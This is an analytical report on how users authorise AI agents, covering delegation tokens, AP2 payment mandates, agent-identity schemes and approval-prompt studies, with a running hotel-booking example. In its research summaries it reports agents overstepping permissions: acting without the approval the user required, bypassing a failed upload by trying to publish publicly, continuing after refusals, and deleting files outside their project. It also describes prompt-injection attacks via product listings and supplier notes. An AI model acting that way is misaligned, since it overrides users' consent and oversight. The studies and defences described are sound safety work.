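The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reviewed the field in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025). It found that existing OAuth methods work fairly well when an agent and its tools belong to one organisation, but much less well when agents delegate to other agents across organisations. Many services still couldn't tell an agent from its user, and there was no common way to narrow permissions with each delegation.

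The newer drafts are meant to fill this gap, but their own examples show how authority can change as it is passed on. In one example from the chain draft, the first agent passes on a policy that allows only the action `cart_op`, and the next passes on one that allows `inventory_check`. Read literally, these policies let the last agent do something its predecessor could not, which breaks the subset rule. Inventory checks may have been meant as part of cart operations, but a program couldn't determine that by comparing the two policies.

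In a fuller example at the end of the draft, the user saw the sentence "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and an attached note explains that the system extended this to inventory operations in the first policy. No agent exceeded the policy it received. The authority grew when the user's sentence was translated into a policy, before the first hop, so the subset rule had no earlier policy to compare it with. This hardly matters for a shopping cart, but if the traveller approves "book a hotel" and the policy also allows airport transfers, the chain will pass on a permission she never gave.

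The sample token in the integration draft would also fail the chain draft's checks. Its delegation is dated 100 seconds after the token was created, and its current actor is not the agent to which the last entry delegated. These are probably editing slips, but the examples had apparently not yet been run through working software.

Agent-to-agent protocols leave most of the handling of permission to the companies that use them. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find and message each other. An agent publishes a card listing its skills and the login methods it accepts. The calling agent obtains a credential separately and sends it in the web request's header, outside the A2A message, and the receiving agent applies its own access rules. If the receiving agent needs further permission during a task, it can mark the task as waiting for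 authorization.

The versions of A2A published in 2025 had no standard field for the user's limits or a delegation chain. The assistant could send the search agent a token built on any of these designs, but it could also send a general credential and write "keep it under €300" in the message. The limit would then hold only as long as each model along the way retained it and passed it on accurately.

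### Whether a valid chain shows consent

Critics can object that a delegation chain proves who passed authority to whom, while consent depends on what the user understood. Every signature on the Lisbon chain could be valid even if the traveller never expected a search agent to be involved.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the consent evidence at the start of the chain records the sentence the user approved, so a reviewer can compare it with what happened. The server can also ask her again when an unfamiliar agent joins. They can also reasonably argue that she didn't need to foresee each step, just as she wouldn't with a human travel agent. If she agreed to a hotel under €300 and got one, the use of a search agent she had never heard of didn't wrong her.

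The replies succeed for actions with clear limits, such as spending. They are weaker for data, because the traveller needs to know who receives it, and some recipients appear in the chain only after she has agreed. The chain also lists only agents that received a token, so it would omit the analytics firm, which doesn't need one to copy each tool call.

A delegation chain is still useful after something has gone wrong. If every company on the route had adopted the system, an investigator could use the chain to find the step where the limit disappeared, and the traveller would not have to ask several companies which of them had booked a €900 suite. The integration draft only recommends consent evidence and makes delegation chains optional, so a company could follow the framework and produce neither.

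### What the chain reveals about the user

A complete chain also reduces privacy, because the last service can learn from it who the user is, which assistant she has, which other agents worked on the task and what she read on the consent page. If the traveller had asked for a wheelchair-accessible room, services that needed only her dates could learn about that request from the evidence passed to them. Liu and colleagues warn that a full chain reveals the entire network of relationships between agents, though their concern is partly for companies that want to hide their suppliers from competitors.

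The drafts recommend that organisations use a different pseudonym for the user at each service, keep summaries short and filter the evidence before sending it on. The integration draft also suggests giving the final service a summary of the chain and using operation codes in the evidence instead of sentences that might contain personal data.

Replacing the text with a code such as `booking-7` protects the user's privacy, but the record no longer shows what she read. Deleting the text later invalidates the server's signature, which covers the text, the confirmation and the time together. The first version of the evidence draft therefore advises companies that expect deletion requests to keep the record at the authorization server and pass on only a reference.

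A reference still reveals the policy to the travel company, which has to run it. The company therefore learns that the traveller will pay up to €300, and it could quote her assistant €299 for a room it would otherwise have offered for €240. She could avoid this by leaving the limit out of the token and trusting the assistant to observe it, but then the travel company would no longer enforce it.

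## Signed instructions for purchases made by agents

The delegation drafts try to cover any task an agent might perform. Payment companies have the narrower problem of showing a shop or a bank that a person agreed to a purchase when only her software was present at checkout. To do this, the companies use a mandate, a signed digital record of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such mandates, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that the agent makes while the user is away (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). The 2025 version had an intent mandate for the user's goal, a cart mandate for the purchase details and a payment mandate for the transfer of money. Some studies still use those names, but the current version has two types of mandate, each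 with an open and a closed form.

### Checkout and payment mandates

A checkout mandate covers what the user buys, and a payment mandate covers how she pays. In its open form a mandate contains limits, and in its closed form it contains one exact purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the work as follows:

| Mandate | Content | Signer | Recipient | What the recipient checks |
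|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Limits on sellers and items | The user | The merchant | Whether the final purchase stays within the limits |
| Closed checkout | One exact purchase | The user, or the agent if she is away | The merchant | Whether it matches the offer the merchant signed |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and timing | The user | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network | Whether the payment stays within the limits |
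| Closed payment | One exact amount, payee and card | The user, or the agent if she is away | The same companies | Whether the signature is valid and the payment belongs to this purchase |

The credential provider is the service, such as a digital wallet, that holds the user's cards. It gets only the payment mandate, so it can approve a payment without learning what the user bought.

The user signs through a "trusted surface", a screen that shows her the mandate, asks her to confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint, and creates the signature. The surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. In one arrangement, it signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave her earlier. In another, the company behind the agent signs with its own key, and merchants trust that company to have asked her first. Merchants then have only the company's word that she agreed, which is also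 the weakness of OAuth consent evidence.

### A booking she approves herself

Suppose the traveller keeps her phone in her hand while the assistant works.

1. The assistant finds a double room in Lisbon, two nights for €286, through the booking aggregator, which acts as the merchant.
2. The aggregator signs the offer, which commits it to providing the room at that price.
3. The assistant asks her wallet which cards it can use and picks one.
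4. It writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and passes both to the trusted surface on her phone.
5. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
6. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the aggregator, which compares the mandate with the offer it signed.
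8. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this booking and takes the €286. The aggregator and the processor return signed receipts.

The payment mandate looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": { "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Booking aggregator" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 28600, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card_1", "type": "card" }
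}
```

The `transaction_id` is a hash, a kind of fingerprint that software calculates from the aggregator's signed offer. The checkout mandate contains the same hash. If the aggregator raised the price to €296 after she confirmed, the new offer would have a different hash and the purchase would fail. For the same reason, a thief could not use her payment mandate for another booking.

How much the traveller has agreed to still depends on what the screen showed her. The signed offer can include terms, such as the 30-day returns in the documentation's sample offer for a pair of trainers. But the table on the documentation's sample confirmation screen, for a $150 rabbit, lists only the name, quantity, price and total. On a screen like that, she could approve a room without finding out that it was non-refundable, even though the offer attached to her signature included that condition.

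AP2 acknowledges that when the user is present, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job as a mandate. Mandates matter more when she isn't there.

### A booking made while she is away

Suppose the user puts her phone away before the assistant has found anything. Before she does, the assistant has to repeat back what it thinks she wants. When she confirms "Lisbon, two nights, under €300", the trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the assistant's public key, so no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows, and the examples in the documentation last an hour.

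The price limit is easy to express:

```
{
  "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max": 29999
}
```

Amounts are in cents, so "under €300" becomes 29999. Mistakes are still possible. The documentation's example of the limit is 100.50, although its rules require a whole number of cents.

The instruction "Lisbon, two nights" is harder to express because AP2 defines only two kinds of limit for checkout mandates: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. It has no field for a city, the dates of a stay or cancellation terms. The payment mandate can contain a date range, but that restricts when the payment happens, not when she stays at the hotel.

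The assistant could search first and list the code of every acceptable room. The mandate would then be precise, but she would have to wait for the search, and the rooms might sell out. The protocol also lets anyone define a new type of limit, so the assistant could use one for cities and nights. But a merchant must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet, so the assistant would have to go back to her for approval with merchants that haven't adopted the new type. The assistant could also leave out the city and the nights, but the mandate would then allow any purchase under €300 from the listed merchants, including a room in Madrid.

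If the industry does agree on fields for cities and nights, the assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key when it finds the €286 room, and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks the amount and the payee. The aggregator checks the city and the nights, even though it profits from the sale. So her price limit gets an independent check, but the rest of her instruction normally gets one only if there is a dispute.

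A travel company that runs the user's policy itself could set its price just below her limit. Signed mandates reduce this risk because the aggregator has to sign its price before it receives any mandate, so it can't price this way unless the assistant mentioned the limit while searching.

Even if every company enforced them perfectly, the limits she signed would leave a lot undecided:

| Undecided | One booking that would pass | Another that would pass |
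|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Free until the day before | Non-refundable |
| Location | In the city centre | Beside the airport |
| Room | A private double | A bunk in a twelve-bed dormitory |
| Add-ons | None | Breakfast and travel insurance |
| Price | €180 | €299 |
| Costs at the hotel | None | A city tax that takes the stay past €300 |

A list of acceptable items would rule out separate add-ons, because a purchase with an extra item fails the check. A merchant could still sell the room and the breakfast as one item. The mandate doesn't cover the city tax if she pays it at the desk.

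A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request may require the user to return and confirm the purchase. This safeguard is useful, but it relies on the merchant to admit its doubts.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its work on replacing passwords, explains that AP2 defines how companies create and share a user's authorization. Verifiable Intent turns that authorization into evidence that a bank, card network or shop can check independently. It links the user to a cryptographic key, records her limits and shows each company only the part of the evidence it needs. It also works without AP2.

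*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' purchases, gives an example in which this evidence is valid but incomplete. A user asks an agent to replace a laptop charger for at most $60 from an approved set of shops. The first credential establishes the user's key, the second gives the agent its limited authority, and the agent produces the final credentials at the checkout. Every check succeeds, but the credentials don't include the user's need for a 100-watt charger of a particular model. *RAILS* proposes recording that requirement separately so the card network can hold or reverse the payment if the wrong charger arrives.

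Google and Mastercard have contributed their systems to the FIDO Alliance. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that, under plans announced on 28 April 2026, one working group will develop payment specifications from these systems and another will study how users can securely delegate actions to agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*.

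Donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance should make it harder for Google to shape the protocol around its own agents, and Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* makes roughly that argument. But the card networks also have commercial interests in the result, and nobody in the arrangement obviously represents the traveller.

### Systems that identify the agent

A merchant may also want to know whether an agent is reputable or controlled by a thief. AP2 mostly leaves that check to other systems, because its designers wanted it to work even with agents that nobody trusts.

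The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on online fashion shopping, says an agent can create, retrieve, update, complete or cancel a checkout session. According to the paper, ACP and AP2 both help establish what is bought and who authorised it, but neither specifies what a person needs to know before approving a purchase. A session describes an exact purchase, so it is closer to AP2's closed mandate than to a set of limits signed in advance.

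Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with the agent's identity. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agent payments from cryptocurrency wallets, distinguishes the protocol from AP2's signed mandates on this basis.

On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. It should help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents, while each company keeps its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company already had its own protocol. The announcement included no specifications, governance or timeline, according to Vaughn's *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* (2026).

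EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, took public comments on its own draft framework until 30 September. It may later add ways to identify an agent and to mark a transaction as made by an agent for a consumer.

| System | Proves who the agent is | Proves what the user allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Only that the agent holds the key she approved | Yes, as limits or as one exact purchase |
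| Verifiable Intent | Links the agent to the user who authorised it | Yes, as limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Not its main purpose | Partly, through a session for one exact purchase |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Not its main purpose |
| Know Your Agent framework | Intended, but without specifications so far | No |
| EMVCo's draft | Perhaps in later publications | No |

Identifying an agent helps a merchant block fraudsters and helps an investigator find the company behind it, but it is weak evidence of consent. When Meta's Muse gave Matt Robb's home address to a buyer, the agent's identity was clear, but Robb hadn't agreed to share his address.

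On 17 September, Mastercard also launched a simpler payment option that lets people give an agent a virtual card, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*. The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require approval before checkout. This might work about as well as a mandate for the traveller's €300 limit, but it would leave a much less detailed record of what she wanted.

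### Whether a mandate proves intent

A valid signature on an AP2 mandate shows that someone with the right key signed certain limits and that nobody has altered them since. AP2's description of its mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" claims too much, because the user may have confirmed the limits without reading them. The agent may also have misunderstood her before it wrote them, and, as with the OAuth policies, later checks can't catch that mistake. The protocol explicitly leaves out how an agent works out what its user wants.

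The agent can also make a bad choice within correct limits. *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), an early independent test of AP2, found that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent carries out but doesn't constrain how it decides. The researchers used prompt injection to influence an agent before anyone signed.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) later reached similar conclusions about version 0.2 in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, which tested the sample software that comes with the protocol. Text in a merchant's product description could often change what the agent bought, while the purchase still passed every check. Some of these texts contained hidden commands. Others only made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product was no longer available, and the agent concluded from it that it should buy the more expensive one. A filter that looks for commands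 would not detect such a claim, because it contains none.

The problem appeared in every Google model the researchers tested and in Google's own shopping assistant, although a model from another company almost always resisted the attacks. The attacks succeeded most often against small, cheap models and with wording that the researchers had refined against undefended agents, so the success rates don't predict how often shoppers will lose money. The tests do show that the weakness remains even when every signature is valid.

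Louck and colleagues also propose a defence in which software would compare the signed purchase with the listing the agent saw, and reject any item or price that didn't match. This would catch altered purchases but not false claims, because a purchase based on a false claim matches its listing. To guard against false claims, the agent would ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user had set a budget. The traveller had set one, so a false claim could move her from a €200 room to a €286 one without anyone asking her.

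Aviv and colleagues examined the whole protocol and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public AP2 service to test, so they built their own. They likewise concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2, ACP and two others, adds that checking each message separately isn't enough, because the authorization, the payment and the service delivered all have to match across the companies involved.

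AP2's security rules are more modest than its slogans. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage, and they can contain financial losses well if the user's wallet enforces them. But someone has to set the limits first. The sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty, as Louck and colleagues point out, so the main protection is the user checking the screen.

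A mandate might also count against her if she complains about the dormitory, because the merchant can show a valid signature and a price under €300. Who should bear the loss is a separate legal question. Mastercard did not tell Sataua who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions.

### Services that mandates leave uncovered

AP2 places duties on the companies that sell the room and handle the payment, but several other services on the Lisbon route can affect the traveller without receiving a mandate.

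A ranking service may decide which hotels appear first in the assistant's results. It does this before anyone signs, and the mandates don't record a commission that moves one hotel up the list. The analytics firm that copies the tool server's calls takes no part in the payment, so it has nothing to verify. The current specification also doesn't cover an assistant handing the search to another company's agent, because it defers delegation between shopping agents.

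The hotel may also be hidden. Aviv and colleagues describe marketplaces that appear to the agent as a single merchant while other companies supply the goods. Her mandate could list the aggregator as the payee without identifying who runs the hotel.

Mandates also don't control where data go. AP2 does limit what each recipient sees of a mandate, so a merchant doesn't have to learn which other sellers she would have accepted. But the specification leaves to separate agreements whether a company may share a mandate or its contents with others. A payment mandate can also include "risk signals" that the trusted surface collected when she confirmed, which gives the payment companies more information about her than the purchase requires. Her passport number isn't part of either mandate, so the mandates don't restrict who receives it.

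Mandates also have no effect where companies haven't adopted them, as noted in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of whether merchants' websites are ready for agents.

### How far people let agents pay

In a survey of fashion shoppers in the US and UK commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7 per cent would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions set in advance, Sataua reports. More than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them at all. Respondents were more interested in help finding deals, and 35 per cent chose price-drop alerts among the features they valued most.

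The survey covers only shopping for clothes, which many people enjoy more than routine purchases such as printer ink. ACI also sells to merchants and has an interest in how they prepare for agents. Still, 7 per cent is so low that a broader sample would have to give a very different result to show that most people want agents to pay on their own. Mastercard expects attitudes to change and told Sataua that wide use of AI is "a matter of when, not if".

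If the figure is roughly right, most people would accept only the first version of the Lisbon booking, and few would use the signed limits that distinguish AP2 from an ordinary checkout.

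## Asking the user to approve actions during a task

If most people want to approve purchases themselves, as the ACI survey suggests, the agent has to stop and ask. It does this with an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse an action during the task, such as "Send your passport number to this booking service?"

Deciding how often to ask is hard. Booking the Lisbon hotel could take dozens of tool calls, and if the traveller has to approve each one, the assistant saves her little effort over booking the room herself. If the assistant asks only at the end, it may already have sent her passport number to a hotel that turned out to be full.

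Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed in April 2026. Prompts protect users well in principle, because nothing sensitive happens without a click, but in practice they turn users into "OK-button machines". Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of prompts. Each click on it widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way of narrowing it again.

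An agent may ask the user before it runs a risky command but never check with them whether it is on the right track. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that agents typically work from start to finish and users inspect only the result. The study's 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, since one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

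### How people respond to repeated prompts

People who see too many approval prompts stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where frequent prompts lead some users to turn them off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action automatically, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

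Fatigue explains only part of this result, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They were working on code that wasn't their own, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than people.

The company also reports that Claude Code's real users approve 97 per cent of prompts. This proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. Some of those plans were probably just poor technical ideas, but the difference still suggests that people think harder about a question that covers the whole task. The traveller might pay more attention to "I'll book through this site, which requires your passport number" than to ten separate requests.

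*Let the Agent Do It?* reports how software practitioners describe their own habits. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and built a survey from the themes in their answers. Of 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

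The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, so they are probably less careful than they reported. They also know far more about software than most travellers do. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent.

According to the study, developers should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the traveller approved five requests while running for a train, an agent that learns from past clicks could wrongly infer that she wants it to stop asking.

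It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. After a while it stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. Suppose the traveller refuses to give her passport number to one booking site. The assistant might reasonably try another site, but she may have meant that no booking site should have the number. The study recommends that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach.

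### How commercial agents ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in late May and early June 2026. They set up new accounts, gave each agent access to an e-mail account or a folder where the product allowed it, tried every permission setting, and then tried to withdraw that access.

| Product | How it asked | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
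| Claude (chat) | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" | Switch off this automatic approval |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Asked for access to files | Withdraw access from an earlier session |
| ChatGPT (chat mode) | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | Had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled | Set any limits |
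| Codex (desktop) | Asked by default, with optional automatic review | Choose automatic review for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, although the researchers had chosen "Needs approval" for that action. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to the company in July. A draft is harmless, but the setting misled users about when the agent would consult them.

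Whether an agent must ask the user for approval can depend on how it reaches a service. ChatGPT needed approval to use Gmail in chat mode, but in agent mode it could open Gmail through its remote browser without asking. Someone who had seen the approval prompts in chat mode could easily expect them in agent mode too.

Michael and Roesner concluded that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. Their findings describe closed products at one point in time. These products change quickly, and automatic review has since become more common. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The reviewer is a classifier that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Claude Code returns to manual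 approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Automatic review by a classifier could be better for the traveller than prompts she doesn't read. In one internal case that Anthropic describes, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. However, a classifier checks whether an action looks dangerous, not whether the user agreed to it. Entering a passport number in a hotel booking form is ordinary, and is wrong here only because it goes against her instruction.

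The same survey covers 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set permissions. Individual settings matter because people want different things. The survey gives the example of a general rule that lets only recognised airlines receive passport data. The rule would frustrate someone using a specialist travel agency and would still share too much for someone who never wants to send their passport number.

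Many of the proposals aim to reduce work for the user, to state rules precisely enough for software to check, or to enforce rules without relying on a language model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, so the commercial products did better here. If users can't withdraw a permission, the system doesn't meet a basic condition of consent, however accurately it enforces their original choice.

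### Approving a bounded region instead of a single call

In May, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConLeash, a research system designed to make "always allow" safer. An ordinary "always allow" permission covers every use of a tool. If a user grants it for a search of a project folder, the agent can also search the user's entire home directory, because both searches use the same tool.

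ConLeash runs on the user's side, between the agent and its MCP servers. It describes each call by where the data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An approved region has the same four parts. A new call is covered only if every part fits inside the approved one:

```
source(call)      ⊑  source(region)
destination(call) ⊑  destination(region)
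sensitivity(call) ⊆  sensitivity(region)
effects(call)     ⊆  effects(region)
```

The symbol ⊑ means "no wider than" (a file is no wider than its folder), and ⊆ means "is included in". If the user has approved reading non-sensitive files in `/project/sales/`, the agent can read another one there without asking. If it tries to delete the file or search `/home/`, ConLeash asks the user again.

The prompt lets users choose how much their answer covers, such as one file or everything in its folder. Users can also write a firm rule in ordinary language, such as "never send files from outside the project to outsiders". ConLeash follows sensitive data through intermediate steps, so the agent can't get round that rule by compressing a file before e-mailing it. A language model sorts the agent's calls and the user's rules into categories, which ordinary code then uses to make the decision.

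Sixteen people tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts, in varying order, and then three more in which ConLeash enforced a rule they had written. They chose "always allow" within a region in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent for the unlimited "always allow" in ordinary prompts. ConLeash also let 41.9 per cent of tool calls proceed by reusing earlier consent.

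These results suggest that people will grant lasting permission more readily when they can see its limits. But with only 16 participants, a few people's habits could change the percentages a lot. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of them moderated each session, which may have encouraged care or favourable answers. The tasks in the comparison were recordings of an agent at work. The figures also count which options people chose, and someone tired of prompts could pick the widest region, so they don't show that participants let fewer harmful calls through.

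In a separate test on 50 real sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues labelled 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved earlier. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and Claude Code's automatic review detected six. The comparison is biased towards ConLeash, because the labels follow its definition of a boundary and Claude Code's review wasn't designed to track earlier consent. Anthropic has also since given its classifier more rules about sharing data. The result still supports distinguishing dangerous actions from actions the user never agreed to. In one session, the agent had permission to work on one project and deleted a folder in another, and the automatic review treated this as a routine file operation.

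ConLeash compiled 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", and it can't express time limits, such as permission for today only. The traveller's rule about her passport is clear, but ConLeash could check only what leaves her assistant. It might let her passport number go to one named booking service and no other, but it couldn't follow the number from there to the hotel. Its design also assumes that the tool servers aren't malicious.

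### When every step is permitted but the result is not

An approval prompt normally describes the next action, but the reason to refuse may come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then asks whether it may send that file to the auditor.

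The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send e-mail, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The user can't tell that sending the file breaks the instruction unless they know how the agent made it.

The same thing could happen on the Lisbon trip without an attacker. The assistant might save the traveller's details, including her passport number, in a document called "trip summary". If it later asked to send the summary to an airport taxi firm, she would probably say yes.

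The proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records where each file came from. A trusted recorder logs the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. If the agent creates a file z′ after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all their origins:

```
L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)
```

Here L(z) is the set of origins recorded for file z. The rule counts a source even if the agent copied nothing from it, because sensitive material could otherwise lose its label when the agent rewrote or renamed it.

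Before an important action, a monitor works out the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's instruction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. The approval screen quotes the user's original words, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the log entries behind that sentence. The screen leaves out the monitor's verdict, so the user has to judge whether sending the file would break the instruction.

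Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers from social media, 20 for each version. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
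| The user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the ledger's layout helps beyond that. The ledger did better than the log by 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. A record of origins should be most useful in these cases, but 30 decisions are too few to be conclusive.

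Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, which is a serious drawback if there are many. The volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests even though they knew that reviewing requests was their task. People would probably pay less attention in daily use, where almost every request is legitimate.

The volunteers saw accurate descriptions prepared by the researchers, so a separate test without people examined whether the monitor could find violations itself. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions.

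When the software blocked everything the monitor classified as a violation or unknown, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 5.0 per cent of the runs containing an attack, down from 43.3 per cent. It completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. A second agent gave similar results. Both agents used small open models that are far weaker than current commercial ones, so their rates of unauthorised actions before blocking are a poor guide to the rates in today's products. The reduction is more informative because a check outside the model produced it.

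The results depended on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor caught only 63.8 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2 per cent. Blocking the unknown cases then meant that the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of its legitimate tasks. On the Lisbon route, most of the record would be missing, because the traveller's assistant can't log what the aggregator or the analytics firm does.

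### What a prompt can do about services the user has never heard of

A prompt is most useful before data leave the traveller's assistant. If she refuses to send her passport number to the tool server, the number can't reach the aggregator, the hotel or anyone else through that call, even if she doesn't know who those companies are. A good prompt would show exactly which details are about to be sent, the original wording of her condition, and whether the booking can continue without those details.

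Once the user approves an action, the prompt has no further effect. The assistant usually has only the tool server's name and the server's description of the tool, with no guarantee that the description is complete. A tool called "search hotels" could send every search to an analytics firm without its description mentioning this.

Searches are also the requests that people are least likely to question. In the practitioner survey, 98.1 per cent said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access protects files from being deleted, but a hotel search still sends out the city and the dates, and an analytics package may add the reason for the trip.

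Describing each recipient's role and the data it needs would help the traveller more than naming every company. If a prompt asked her to approve an aggregator, a payment processor and a fraud-scoring service by name, she would have no way to judge them, much as with the vendor lists in cookie banners. To describe the recipients, the assistant would need the tool server to disclose its partners before the call, and it can only ask. If the server doesn't disclose them, the assistant should at least tell her in the prompt that the number may go to companies it can't identify.

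### Whether a clear boundary can replace most prompts

Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the analytics company Stormly, told ITPro that a consent pop-up for every step "would make agents almost pointless". He thinks it is enough that the agent stays inside a clear boundary and that someone can reconstruct how it got from the request to the result.

The evidence on fatigue and the comparison with human travel agents both support him. But somebody has to set the boundary, and people may be reluctant to do it. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned tasks.

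One group decided whether to approve each action. A second decided only on actions that a model had picked out. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The third group blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 per cent for the first group and 54 per cent for the second. Only the difference between the first and third groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

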